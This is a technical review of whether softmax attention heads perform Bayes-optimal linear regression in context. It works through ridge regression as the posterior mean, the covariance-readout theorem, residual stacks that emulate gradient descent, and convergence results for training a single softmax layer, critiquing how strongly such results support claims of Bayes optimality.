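# Does softmax attention perform Bayes-optimal linear regression in context? The theorems and the evidence from trained transformers

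## In-context linear regression and what Bayes-optimal means

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to solve a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a large language model given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" will usually continue with "dog". Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, do this in a single pass over the prompt. How they do it is hard to study in natural language, because no one can write down the best possible answer to compare with the model's.

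Linear regression avoids that problem. The prompt contains pairs (x, y) that follow an unknown linear rule, then a new x, and the model must predict its y. Statisticians know the best possible predictor for this task, so researchers can compare its predictions directly with those of a transformer trained on the task. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work and found that its transformer performed close to least squares. A large theoretical literature followed, much of it about attention, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different places in the prompt. Some of these papers conclude that attention is "Bayes-optimal" for linear regression, or that it "implements" gradient descent or ridge regression, but each of these terms is used for several quite different claims.

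### The task

For each prompt the experimenter draws a fresh task vector w, the d hidden coefficients of the linear rule. Next come L inputs x₁, …, x_L from a distribution with covariance matrix Σ (the identity matrix I in the simplest case), each with a label

yᵢ = w·xᵢ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The prompt closes with a query input x_q whose label the experimenter masks, normally by writing 0 in its place. In most of the theory each example forms one token, a vector that the transformer processes as a unit: zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the examples and z_q = (x_q, 0) for the query. The extra zero carries no information about the missing label, as Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, point out.

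The model returns a prediction ŷ with error (ŷ − y)², and training lowers the average of this error over many prompts. Because w changes from prompt to prompt, memorising one rule doesn't help, and the weights have to store a procedure for predicting from the examples. Ordinary least squares is also such a procedure, and *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that it can be viewed as an in-context learner for linear models. The transformer is unusual because it gets its procedure from optimisation over prompts. Garg and colleagues say that a model in-context learns a class of functions up to ε if its average error over such prompts is at most ε, regardless of how its weights were obtained.

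### Softmax attention and linear attention

A softmax attention head has a query matrix Q, a key matrix K and a value matrix V. In the description that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives, the query vector is a request, each key is an address, and each value is the content stored there. To produce an output at the query position, the head scores every example against the request, turns the scores into weights, and averages the values:

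sᵢ = (K zᵢ)·(Q z_q) / √d_k

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / ∑ⱼ exp(sⱼ)

output = ∑ᵢ aᵢ V zᵢ

Here d_k is the dimension of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores moderate in size. The sums run over the L examples. Some papers also let the query token attend to itself, which matters little when L is large. The weight matrices affect the result only through two products. The key-query matrix KᵀQ determines what the head attends to, and the output-value matrix OV determines what it passes on, where O is a final matrix applied to the average.

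Linear attention drops the exponential and its normalisation, so that the scores themselves are the weights:

output = (1/L) ∑ᵢ [(K zᵢ)·(Q z_q)] V zᵢ

Some papers leave out the factor 1/L, since the weights can absorb it when every prompt has the same length.

A layer applies attention at each position and then, usually, a small feed-forward network to each token separately. It can run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combine their outputs. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so later layers can still use the original tokens.

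In the simplest choice of weights, K and Q copy the input part of a token and V copies the label. Linear attention then returns (1/L) ∑ᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q), which equals the prediction after one gradient descent step of rate 1 from zero coefficients on the loss (1/2L) ∑ᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². Softmax attention instead returns a weighted average of the labels, with more weight on examples whose inputs align with the query. This average stays within the range of labels in the prompt unless the output-value matrix rescales it. Softmax attention's link to linear regression appears in long prompts, where under suitable conditions the output approaches the query multiplied by a matrix built from the tokens' joint covariance. Xu and Fang (2026) call this limit a covariance readout in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*.

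### Ridge regression as the posterior mean

Write D for the L examples. For any prediction ŷ, the expected squared error splits in two:

E[(y − ŷ)² | D, x_q] = Var(y | D, x_q) + (E[y | D, x_q] − ŷ)²

The predictor does not affect the variance. The other term is zero when ŷ = E[y | D, x_q], which equals E[w | D]·x_q because the noise has mean zero. So the Bayes predictor is the inner product of the query with the posterior mean of the task vector, which is the average of w weighted by how probable each value is given the examples.

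To get a formula one needs a prior. Suppose each coordinate of w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ², independently of the others. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the likelihood of the labels, and the negative logarithm of the product is, up to a constant,

(1/2σ²) ∑ᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (1/2τ²) |w|².

This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian and its mean sits at its peak, the w that makes the expression smallest. Multiplying through by 2σ² leaves the least-squares objective plus a penalty λ|w|² with λ = σ²/τ². That is ridge regression. Setting the gradient to zero gives

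ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X has the inputs as its rows and y stacks the labels. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, use this formula as their benchmark for noisy data. The right penalty depends on how a paper scales its prior. Mahankali and colleagues take τ² = 1, so λ = σ², while He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, take τ² = 1/d, so λ = dσ².

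Ridge becomes least squares when λ goes to zero, either because the noise vanishes or because the prior becomes infinitely wide. With fewer examples than dimensions, many task vectors fit noiseless data exactly, and ridge converges to the one with the smallest norm. The two methods also converge as L grows at a fixed noise level, since XᵀX grows roughly in proportion to L while λ stays fixed. The ridge formula does not contain Σ. It uses XᵀX, computed from the prompt's inputs, so the matrix to invert differs from prompt to prompt, and computing that inverse is most of the difficulty for attention.

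### A worked example

Suppose d = 1, the prior variance τ² is 1, the noise variance σ² is 0.5, and the prompt contains the examples (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8). The sum of xᵢ² is 5 and the sum of xᵢyᵢ is 1.2 + 3.6 = 4.8. Least squares divides the second sum by the first and gets 0.96. Ridge adds λ = 0.5 to the denominator and gets 4.8/5.5 = 0.873, which is closer to the prior mean of zero. One gradient step of rate 1 on the average loss, starting from zero, gives 4.8/2 = 2.4 because it divides by the number of examples instead of the sum of xᵢ².

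How much do the differences cost? Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, note that the smallest achievable expected squared error, averaged over queries with identity covariance, is the trace of the posterior covariance. In one dimension this is just the posterior variance, here 0.5/5.5 = 0.091. Any other estimate of w pays the square of its distance from 0.873 on top. For the query x_q = 1, and measuring error against the noise-free value w·x_q:

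| Predictor | Prediction | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (Bayes) | 0.873 | 0.091 |
| Least squares | 0.96 | 0.099 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0.85 |
| Softmax head, plainest weights | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| One gradient step, rate 1 | 2.4 | 2.42 |

Least squares does nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal predictor here. The gradient step does worse than ignoring the prompt, though a smaller learning rate would fix much of this. The softmax head puts weight 0.27 on the label 1.2 and 0.73 on the label 1.8. Its prediction stays between those labels however its scores are scaled, and only a smaller output-value factor could lower it to 0.873.

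### Three meanings of "Bayes-optimal"

**The population regressor.** With infinitely many examples of the same task, the prompt determines w completely and the prior no longer matters. Xu and Fang call the resulting rule the "Bayes/OLS regressor", where OLS stands for ordinary least squares. A predictor that converges to this rule as L grows is optimal in the limit. This is a weak property because every consistent estimator has it, meaning every estimator that approaches the true value as examples accumulate. Examples include least squares, ridge with any fixed penalty (even a badly wrong one), and, when Σ = I, averaging the products yᵢxᵢ, which is the gradient step that gave 2.4 above.

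Garg and colleagues use this averaging estimator as a baseline and describe it, along with a nearest-neighbour rule, as "consistent (but sub-optimal)". Without noise, and with standard Gaussian inputs and task vectors, a short calculation gives its expected squared error per dimension as (d + 1)/L. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples, this is 0.525, compared with 1 for always predicting zero and 0 for least squares. A theorem that a softmax head reaches the population regressor in the limit is therefore no evidence that the head weighs a prior against noise, which is what makes a computation Bayesian. When Σ is not the identity, plain averaging is not even consistent. The average of yᵢxᵢ is then a noisy estimate of Σw, as Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, and the model needs a preconditioner close to Σ⁻¹ to recover w.

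**The Bayes predictor at finite L.** In this more demanding sense, which most readers will have in mind, the model must give the posterior mean with the right amount of shrinkage after any number of examples, whether two or ten. This predictor is defined only once a prior is specified. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) compares two cases. If task vectors come from a Gaussian, the Bayes predictor is ridge regression. If training used only a finite list of task vectors, the best predictor for the training distribution is the discrete-prior estimator, an average over the listed tasks that gives most weight to those that fit the prompt best. Suppose the worked example had only two possible tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, equally likely. This prior has the same mean and variance as the Gaussian one, but the examples rule out −1 almost entirely, so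 the Bayes prediction becomes 1.00 instead of 0.873.

Some results come close to this standard. He and colleagues prove that their trained multi-head model is nearly Bayes-optimal "up to a proportional factor", which describes the size of its error. The model implements a corrected form of gradient descent, and its predictions can differ from those of ridge regression on any given prompt.

**The best predictor the architecture can express.** A small model may be as good as its design permits and still fall short of Bayes. Mahankali and colleagues prove a result of this kind for one layer of linear attention with a single head. With standard Gaussian inputs and tasks, the weights that minimise the training loss produce

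ŷ = η ∑ᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q),

a single gradient step with a well-chosen rate. The layer cannot match ridge exactly, because it can only compute low-degree polynomials of the inputs and ridge needs the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I. Their expression for the best rate works out to η = 1/(L + d + 1 + σ²). In the worked example that is 1/4.5, and the prediction is 1.07. This is far better than 2.4, and still some way from 0.873.

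This is consistent with Raj and Reddy's finding that one-layer linear attention is optimal for Gaussian priors, because they take a different limit. They let L go to infinity and raise the noise variance in proportion to L, so uncertainty about w remains while XᵀX/L converges to the identity. The inverse is then the same for every prompt, so fixed weights can store it. For priors with a tree-like structure, they find that several layers outperform one, even when both are allowed to pass the same total amount of information between tokens. The best predictor for an architecture therefore depends on the prior and on L, and "optimal" in this sense is hard to interpret unless a paper gives both.

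### Three meanings of "implements"

The weakest claim is that suitable weights exist. Akyürek and colleagues construct transformers that take a gradient step on one example, using a constant number of layers and a hidden size proportional to d. With a hidden size proportional to d², the transformers can update a ridge solution for one new example. Akyürek and colleagues note that these bounds concern what suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. Xu and Fang also set their weights by hand, computing keys and queries from the inputs and values from the labels, and they keep those weights frozen in their experiments.

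Such weights can exist without training finding them. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) raises this doubt about an earlier construction, then reports that training attention-only transformers does produce weights matching its own simpler construction. A theorem about the global minimum of the training loss, like the one by Mahankali and colleagues, identifies the weights that training should reach but does not prove that training reaches them. For one-layer linear attention, Mahankali and colleagues credit concurrent work by Zhang and colleagues with proving that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, converges to the global minimum. These results do not automatically apply to language models. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) distinguishes the claim that some weights make in-context learning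 equivalent to gradient descent from the much stronger claim that any weights from ordinary pretraining do, and argues that the published equivalence claims are too strong for real-world models.

The strongest claim is that the model's internal steps match the algorithm's. Matching outputs cannot establish this, because different algorithms can reach the same final prediction. In the worked example, ridge regression that takes in one example at a time gives 0.8 after the first pair and 0.873 after the second. Gradient descent on the ridge objective, with a learning rate of 0.2, gives 0.48, then 0.70, then 0.79, and gradually converges to the same 0.873.

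Akyürek and colleagues test agreement between predictions separately from the inner steps. To study the inner steps, they train probes, small auxiliary networks that try to recover quantities such as Xᵀy from the transformer's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, which means changing an internal vector and checking whether the output moves as the proposed algorithm predicts. Raj and Reddy run such interventions on their trained linear-attention models. For full transformers, Lu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no clear consensus had emerged on which algorithm underlies in-context linear regression.

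## The covariance-readout theorem for softmax attention

Softmax attention is strongly nonlinear, so it is not obvious why a softmax head should be good at linear regression. Xu and Fang's covariance-readout theorem gives a reason. In the long-prompt limit, the head's output depends on the tokens' joint covariance, which encodes the task because each token contains an input and its label. Xu and Fang then argue that stacked heads approach the Bayes-optimal predictor, and the second half of their paper uses the same limit to explain why language models repeat themselves. The theorem is sound and fairly simple, but the conclusion about Bayes optimality is much weaker than it sounds.

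### The output as a tilted average

Take a head with key, query and value matrices K, Q and V. The score of token i is (K zᵢ)·(Q z_q)/√d_k, which is the same as p·zᵢ with

p = KᵀQ z_q / √d_k.

The vector p contains everything the query contributes. Because V acts linearly, it makes no difference whether the head applies it before or after averaging, so the output is V z̄(p), where

z̄(p) = ∑ᵢ zᵢ exp(p·zᵢ) / ∑ᵢ exp(p·zᵢ).

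This is a weighted average of the tokens, with more weight on those further along p. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. When p = 0, all tokens have equal weight, and a longer p shifts more of the weight to the tokens furthest along it.

Now let the prompt length L grow. After division by L, the numerator and the denominator are both ordinary averages, and the law of large numbers takes each of them to its expectation:

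z̄(p) → m(p) = E[z exp(p·z)] / E[exp(p·z)].

Xu and Fang use a version of the law for stationary and ergodic sequences. It allows tokens to depend on one another, as long as their distribution stays the same along the prompt and averages over one long prompt match expectations. The regression task meets both conditions only when the task vector w is fixed. The expectations are therefore over examples of a single task, so the limit retains information about w.

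The function Λ(p) = log E[exp(p·z)] is the log moment generating function of the tokens, and its gradient is m(p), so the head's output converges to V∇Λ(p). In one dimension, if the tokens are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s², then Λ(p) = s²p²/2 and m(p) = s²p, a straight line whose slope is the variance. If the tokens are instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, then Λ(p) = log cosh p and m(p) = tanh p. The slope of this curve at p = 0 also equals the variance, which is 1, but the curve levels off because a weighted average of the tokens must lie between −1 and 1.

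The initial slope equals the token covariance for any tokens with mean zero and finite exponential moments. Let Γ denote this joint covariance of the tokens' entries, while Σ remains the covariance of the inputs alone. When p is small, exp(p·z) is close to 1 + p·z, so softmax attention behaves like linear attention and m(p) ≈ Γp. Small scores therefore always produce a covariance readout, and the theorem is interesting because it also covers scores that are not small.

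### Where the covariance comes from

Suppose first that no rotation or reflection about the origin changes the distribution of the tokens. Then rotating or reflecting p does the same to the tilted mean m(p), so m(Rp) = R m(p) for every rotation or reflection R. If R leaves p in place, this equation becomes m(p) = R m(p), so R leaves m(p) in place too. The only vectors that stay in place under every such R are those on the line through the origin and p. Hence m(p) = γp, where γ can depend only on the length of p.

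The number γ is also positive. The distribution of the score s = p·z is symmetric about zero, so the average of s·exp(s) equals the average of s·sinh(s), which is never negative.

Real inputs rarely look the same in every direction. Xu and Fang therefore allow elliptical tokens, z = Bu, where u is rotation-invariant and the invertible matrix B stretches and mixes its coordinates. The score p·z equals (Bᵀp)·u, so a tilt of z by p is a tilt of u by Bᵀp. By the previous argument, the tilted mean of u is γBᵀp. Multiplying by B to return to the original tokens gives

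m(p) = γBBᵀp = γΓp,

since BBᵀ is the covariance of z when u has identity covariance. The stretch B enters once through the scores and once through the tokens that the head averages, and the two together make up the covariance. With p written out, the limit of the head's output is

(γ/√d_k) V Γ KᵀQ z_q.

Xu and Fang describe this as a linear function of the query, which is right for the direction of z̄(p), but γ can change with the size of the scores. In the example with tokens of +1 and −1, γ is tanh(p)/p, so doubling the query does not double the output.

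### The Gaussian case

For Gaussian tokens the limit really is linear. The Gaussian density contributes −½zᵀΓ⁻¹z to the exponent and the tilt contributes p·z. Completing the square gives

p·z − ½zᵀΓ⁻¹z = −½(z − Γp)ᵀΓ⁻¹(z − Γp) + ½pᵀΓp.

The last term does not involve z, so it cancels in the ratio. This leaves a Gaussian with mean Γp and the same covariance as before. So γ = 1 for scores of any size, and the head returns VΓp.

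This result predates Xu and Fang's paper. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) contains it as a lemma that also covers tokens with a nonzero mean, in which case the mean is added to Γp. Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026) derive it by the same completion of the square in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, and point out that a head with a finite prompt is nonlinear and becomes linear only in the limit.

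In the limit of an infinitely long Gaussian prompt, linear attention with the same weights gives the same output as softmax attention, so the exponential adds nothing to what linear attention can do. The linear output is the average of (p·zᵢ)V zᵢ, which converges to VΓp for any tokens with mean zero, Gaussian or not. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) states the equivalence for softmax and normalised linear heads whose values have no bias term.

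How much does the extension from Gaussian to elliptical tokens add for regression? With label noise, nothing. If the token (x, y) is elliptical, so is (x, ε), because ε = y − w·x is a linear function of the token. But ε is independent of x, and an elliptical vector can split into independent parts only if it is Gaussian. The extension does help when the labels are noiseless. Then y is itself a linear function of x, and the token inherits whatever elliptical shape the inputs have. (Γ is singular in this case, which the theorem as stated rules out, but the argument above works without change.)

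The covariance readout can fail when the token distribution is not elliptical. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, derive the limit for tokens drawn from several Gaussian clusters with a common covariance. The output is the sum of a linear term, which uses the within-cluster covariance, and an average of the cluster centres with weights that depend on the query. For one-dimensional tokens in two equally likely clusters, centred at +1 and −1 and each with variance 0.1, their formula gives m(p) = 0.1p + tanh p. The overall variance is 1.1, so a covariance readout would be 1.1p. The two agree to within 1% at p = 0.1, but at p = 3 the head returns 1.30, while the covariance readout would be 3.3. If the inputs in a regression prompt form clusters like these, the head's prediction is roughly linear in the query only while the scores are small.

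### How long the prompt has to be

For a fixed query, Xu and Fang bound the expected squared distance between the tilted average and its limit:

E|z̄(p) − m(p)|² ≤ C τ tr(Γ)/L.

The trace tr(Γ) is the total variance of a token's entries, and C is a constant. Doubling the number of examples halves the bound. The factor τ = 1 + 2∑√α(k) accounts for dependence between tokens, where the mixing coefficient α(k) measures how strongly tokens at least k places apart depend on each other. Independent tokens have τ = 1. The theorem requires τ to be finite and tails to be no heavier than those of a Gaussian.

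The query must also be small enough that pᵀΓp, the variance of the scores across the prompt, is at most 1. This condition matters because a larger variance concentrates the weights on fewer examples. A common measure of how many examples effectively contribute to a weighted average is 1/∑aᵢ², which for Gaussian tokens and a long prompt is close to L·exp(−pᵀΓp). By this measure, about 37% of the examples contribute when the score variance is 1, and fewer than 2% when it is 4.

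The condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose Σ is the identity and the head scores examples by xᵢ·x_q/√d. The score variance is then |x_q|²/d, which averages 1, so nearly half of all queries violate the bound when d = 16. The limit still holds for these queries, but with a worse constant.

Two other papers study what happens when large queries count as well. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, average the squared error over all queries and obtain a bound of order ln L divided by a power of L, where the power depends on the weights and can be small. Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2026), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, confirm the rate for queries of limited size: their error, which is not squared, falls as 1/√L, with a constant that grows exponentially with the allowed size. For averages of the output over all the tokens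 in the prompt, they find the slower rate L^(−β). Their prediction for Gaussian tokens, which matched simulations in four dimensions, is

β = 1/(2(1 + H²)),

where H is the largest score between two tokens of unit length, with length measured relative to the covariance. For identity covariance and scores divided by √d, H is 1/√d. With 16 inputs that makes β equal to 0.47, barely below the usual 0.5. Without the division H is 1 and β drops to 0.25, so the prompt must be 16 times as long to halve the error. Xu and Fang's rate is therefore a fair description of a head with scaled scores and an ordinary query, but it does not carry over to heads with sharply peaked attention.

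Boursier and Boyer note that including the query token, with its label of 0, in the average changes neither the limit nor the rate. It can matter in short prompts, though, because a token's score with itself tends to be high. In the 16-input prompts from Xu and Fang's experiments, a typical query token gets about as much weight as ten ordinary examples, which pulls the prediction towards zero.

### From covariance to regression

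So far the tokens could be any vectors. In the regression task each token is a pair (x, y) with y = w·x + ε, and the joint covariance Γ has four blocks:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | Σ | Σw |
| y | wᵀΣ | wᵀΣw + σ² |

The block wᵀΣ, the cross-covariance between label and inputs, encodes the task in a form the head can use. Xu and Fang read it out with the plain weights introduced earlier, which use inputs as keys and queries and labels as values. For Gaussian tokens, the output converges to wᵀΣx_q/√d, and the known factor 1/√d is easy to remove by rescaling.

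The remaining expression, wᵀΣx_q, is the infinite-prompt version of the one-step gradient descent prediction. For a candidate rule b, the population loss is ½E(y − b·x)², with gradient Σb − Σw. One step from b = 0 with learning rate 1 gives b = Σw, so the prediction at x_q is wᵀΣx_q.

The population regressor is w·x_q, so the readout has an extra factor of Σ. Suppose Σ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.25, and both w and x_q are (1, 1). The cross-covariance block is then (1, 0.25), and the readout is 1.25 when it should be 2. The second input varies less than the first, so it covaries less with the label, and the head gives it a quarter of the correct coefficient. Rescaling the output does not fix this, because the factor of 1.6 that corrects this query would also change the readout for (1, 0) from 1, which is correct, to 1.6. For the query (1, −2), even the sign is wrong, since the readout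 is 0.5 and the population regressor gives −1.

A single head can do better with different weights. If the input block of KᵀQ is √d_k·Σ⁻¹ instead of the identity, the limit becomes

wᵀΣΣ⁻¹x_q = w·x_q,

which is the population regressor exactly. In the example, the factor 4 from Σ⁻¹ cancels the 0.25 and the prediction is 2. These weights make the scores large, with a variance of about d for a typical query, so for a finite prompt it is better to shrink the key-query matrix and enlarge the output-value matrix by the same factor. The limit does not change for Gaussian tokens, since it depends only on the product of the two. Boursier and Boyer show that training on long prompts leads a head to weights of this kind, as the next section explains.

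However, the weights can hold only one inverse, which works if all prompts share the same Σ. If the head with the inverse of diag(1, 0.25) receives a prompt in which both inputs have variance 1, it predicts 1 + 4 = 5 for the same w and x_q, but the correct answer is still 2.

### The residual stack

Xu and Fang's remedy is depth. Instead of storing an inverse, they repeat the gradient step, using a device that *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* introduced in 2022 for linear attention. Each layer leaves the inputs alone and updates the labels, so that after k layers the label slot of example j holds the part of the label that the current rule b_k has not explained:

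r_j = y_j − b_k·x_j.

The covariance between these residuals and the inputs is Σ(w − b_k), which is exactly the negative gradient of the population loss at b_k. So the plain head, applied to the residuals, reads out the next gradient step. Every token subtracts η times this readout from its own slot, where η is the step size, and the slot then holds the residual for the rule

b_{k+1} = b_k + ηΣ(w − b_k).

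The query's slot starts at 0 instead of a label, so after k layers it contains −b_k·x_q, and flipping the sign gives the prediction. Written out in full, starting from b₀ = 0, the rule is

b_k = (I − (I − ηΣ)ᵏ)w.

If η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of Σ, the power shrinks to zero and b_k approaches w. In the example with Σ = diag(1, 0.25) and a step size of 1, the predictions are 1.25 after one layer, 1.44 after two, 1.58 after three and 1.90 after eight. An advantage over the single head with a stored inverse is that the same weights work for every Σ in the stable range, because the covariance comes from the prompt.

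Xu and Fang state that their construction assumes the long-prompt limit is a good approximation at every position in the prompt. Every example has to compute its own update, so the residuals are correct only if the limit holds at every position. But the attention is causal, meaning that a token can use only itself and the tokens before it. Xu and Fang's finite-prompt error bound at position j falls as 1/√j.

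This is false for the first token, which can attend only to itself, so the head returns that token's own residual. In the version Xu and Fang run, with 16 inputs, each layer multiplies the head's output by √16 = 4 to undo the scaling of the scores, and then by η. Each layer therefore multiplies the first token's residual by 1 − 4η, whatever w is. With their step size of 0.01, this factor is 0.96, so 72% of the label remains after eight layers.

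For a fixed number of layers, the result probably still holds in the limit even though the assumption fails. Any fixed set of early positions receives a vanishing share of the query's attention as L grows, and errors of size 1/√j at position j average about 2/√L over the whole prompt. In practice, the step size matters. With η = 1, the first token's residual is multiplied by −3 at each layer, so after eight layers it is 6,561 times its original size. By the last layer it would badly disturb the query's prediction even in a prompt of 1,000 examples. Other tokens among roughly the first ten have the same problem, because they too give most of their attention to themselves.

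Letting all the labelled examples attend to one another would avoid this. In the model that Goel and colleagues analyse, every token attends to the full context. The same Gaussian calculation then applies at each layer, because a linear map of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian.

### The experiments

Xu and Fang test their formulas on simulated prompts with 16-dimensional inputs and 4-dimensional labels. For every task they draw a diagonal Σ with entries between 0.25 and 1 and a matrix of standard Gaussian coefficients, and they add no noise. They set all the weights by hand instead of training them. They run the single head on 512 tasks for each prompt length and the stack, which has eight layers and a step size of 0.01, on 256. They compare the outputs with the theoretical gradient-descent prediction using squared error and cosine similarity.

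The outputs approach their targets as the prompts get longer, and Xu and Fang call the match "essentially exact already at a few hundred demonstrations". In a separate test with randomly chosen weights and tokens of 32 to 256 dimensions, the predicted alignment improves along the prompt. All the inputs in these experiments are Gaussian, so they don't test the extension to other elliptical distributions.

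The experiments confirm that the head and the stack compute what the theory predicts. They do not show that either one is a good regression method, because the targets are gradient-descent predictions and not the population regressor. For the stack the two are very far apart. Xu and Fang do not report the following comparison, but it follows directly from their settings. Along an input axis with variance v, k gradient steps recover the fraction

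1 − (1 − ηv)ᵏ

of the true coefficient. With k = 8:

| Step size η | Variance 0.25 | Variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (used in the experiment) | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 90% | 100% |

So the target that the eight-layer stack matches so well recovers only about 2 to 8% of the population regressor. A stack that matched it perfectly would still have, on average, 89% of the squared error of always predicting zero. The single head would have 13% if it perfectly matched its target, which is one step of size 1. At a step size of 0.01, a stack would need about 920 layers to recover 90% of the coefficient on an axis with variance 0.25. At a step size of 1, it would need eight, if the early positions did not cause trouble.

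Such small steps also make the experiment a weak test of depth. The fractions recovered by eight steps of 0.01 and by a single step of 0.08 differ by at most 3.5% of their value, so a stack that iterates would be hard to distinguish from one head with a small output-value factor.

Cosine similarity doesn't measure any of this because it ignores length. A prediction at 5% of the right size scores 1 if it points in the right direction. Direction is still informative with four outputs, but the usual task has only one, and the cosine of two nonzero numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't.

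### What "Bayes-optimal alignment" amounts to

Xu and Fang's concluding claim that their result "establishes Bayes-optimal alignment for linear regression" is true for the single head with plain weights only when Σ is a multiple of the identity. Otherwise the head aligns with wᵀΣx_q, which can have the opposite sign to the Bayes prediction, as it does for the query (1, −2) above.

The stack comes closer to Bayes optimality. As the prompt length and then the number of layers go to infinity, its prediction converges to the population regressor in both size and direction. This is Bayes optimality only in the weakest sense. By comparison, least squares recovers the rule exactly from 16 examples in Xu and Fang's noiseless task.

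The construction does not resemble the Bayes predictor for a finite prompt, which depends on the noise variance σ². In Γ, σ² appears only in the variance of the label, and the plain weights do not use that entry. Stopping gradient descent after a few layers shrinks the coefficients, much as ridge regression does. But the number of layers and the step size fix the amount of shrinkage in advance, whereas the right amount falls as examples accumulate and rises with the noise.

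## A single softmax layer trained on long prompts

Xu and Fang set their weights by hand, which leaves open whether training would find similar ones. Researchers first answered this question for linear attention, whose loss is a polynomial in the weights and so is much easier to analyse. Boursier and Boyer extended the answer to softmax by showing that softmax and linear layers train in nearly the same way when prompts are long and Gaussian. Their theorem guarantees that a single softmax layer learns linear regression in the long-prompt limit. But at any given prompt length, a single softmax head does worse than a linear one, and both fall well short of ridge regression.

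### One layer of linear attention

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reported from experiments that a trained layer of linear attention behaves like one gradient step on the prompt. In 2023 three groups independently proved versions of this: Mahankali and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*, and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*.

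The proof by Mahankali and colleagues shows why the layer learns a gradient step. The layer always computes some coefficient vector ŵ from the prompt and applies it to the query. Averaged over queries, the training loss is a constant plus the expected squared distance between ŵ and the ridge solution, so training moves the layer towards the Bayes predictor. But the layer can build ŵ only from sums of products such as xᵢxᵢᵀ and yᵢxᵢ. With the right learning rate η, the gradient step η∑ᵢ yᵢxᵢ and the ridge solution have the same correlations with everything the layer can build. Replacing the ridge solution with the gradient step as the target therefore changes the loss only by a constant, and the layer can match this new target exactly.

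When the inputs have covariance Σ, the best layer also applies a preconditioner A:

ŵ = A · (1/L) ∑ᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

For task vectors with identity covariance, minimising the expected error over A gives

A = [(1 + 1/L)Σ + ((tr Σ + σ²)/L) I]⁻¹.

If Σ = I, A is the identity multiplied by L/(L + d + 1 + σ²), which matches the learning rate from the one-step theorem. As L grows, A approaches Σ⁻¹.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also identified the weights at which gradient flow ends. In the infinite-prompt limit, as Boursier and Boyer state the result, the input block of the key-query matrix converges to

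tr(Σ⁻²)^(−1/4) Σ⁻¹

and the factor that multiplies the label converges to tr(Σ⁻²)^(1/4). The two scalars cancel, so only Σ⁻¹ affects the prediction. They appear because the two blocks start out equal in size and gradient flow keeps them equal. For Σ = diag(1, 0.25), the key-query block is diag(0.49, 1.97) and the label factor is 2.03. Their product is diag(1, 4), the inverse that the single head in the previous section needed.

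### Carrying the result over to softmax

With infinitely many Gaussian tokens, softmax and linear attention give the same output for the same weights. To extend this result to training, Boursier and Boyer also need the gradients to agree. A softmax head returns a weighted average of the tokens, and the derivative of that average with respect to the tilt p is the tokens' weighted covariance. In a long Gaussian prompt, this weighted covariance approaches the ordinary joint covariance Γ, which is also the derivative of the linear readout Γp. The two layers therefore have nearly the same gradients during training when their weights are the same.

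The proof compares two copies of the softmax layer that start from the same weights. One trains on infinite prompts, where it is equivalent to linear attention, and the other trains on prompts of length L. Their gradients differ slightly, and the gap between their weights can grow exponentially with training time. The proof therefore fixes a time T by which the infinite-prompt copy has nearly converged, then makes L large enough to keep the gap small up to T. After T, gradient flow cannot raise the loss of the finite-prompt copy, so its final loss cannot be much higher than that of the infinite-prompt copy. The argument works for in-context tasks well beyond regression, provided that the loss is smooth, the tokens have light tails and the infinite-prompt weights stay bounded.

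For regression, Boursier and Boyer assume noiseless labels, standard Gaussian task vectors, and Gaussian inputs with one fixed, invertible covariance Σ. They prove that for every ε > 0 there is a length L(ε) such that gradient flow on prompts of any length L ≥ L(ε) ends with a risk at most ε above the Bayes risk. Training and evaluation use the same prompt length.

The theorem also requires a special initialisation. The key-query matrix is initially zero except for its input block, which is α times a positive semidefinite matrix of norm 1. The value matrix initially uses only the label, scaled by the same α. Training preserves this pattern, which keeps the analysis manageable. α must also be small, below 0.95 when Σ = I and d = 5. These conditions probably just make the proof easier, because the experiments converge from ordinary random weights.

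The fixed Σ is a more serious restriction, because the weights can store the inverse of only one covariance matrix. The result was still the first convergence guarantee for softmax attention on in-context regression with inputs whose coordinates are correlated or have unequal variances. Boursier and Boyer credit Chen and colleagues (2024) with explicit convergence rates that also cover layers with several heads, but only when Σ = I.

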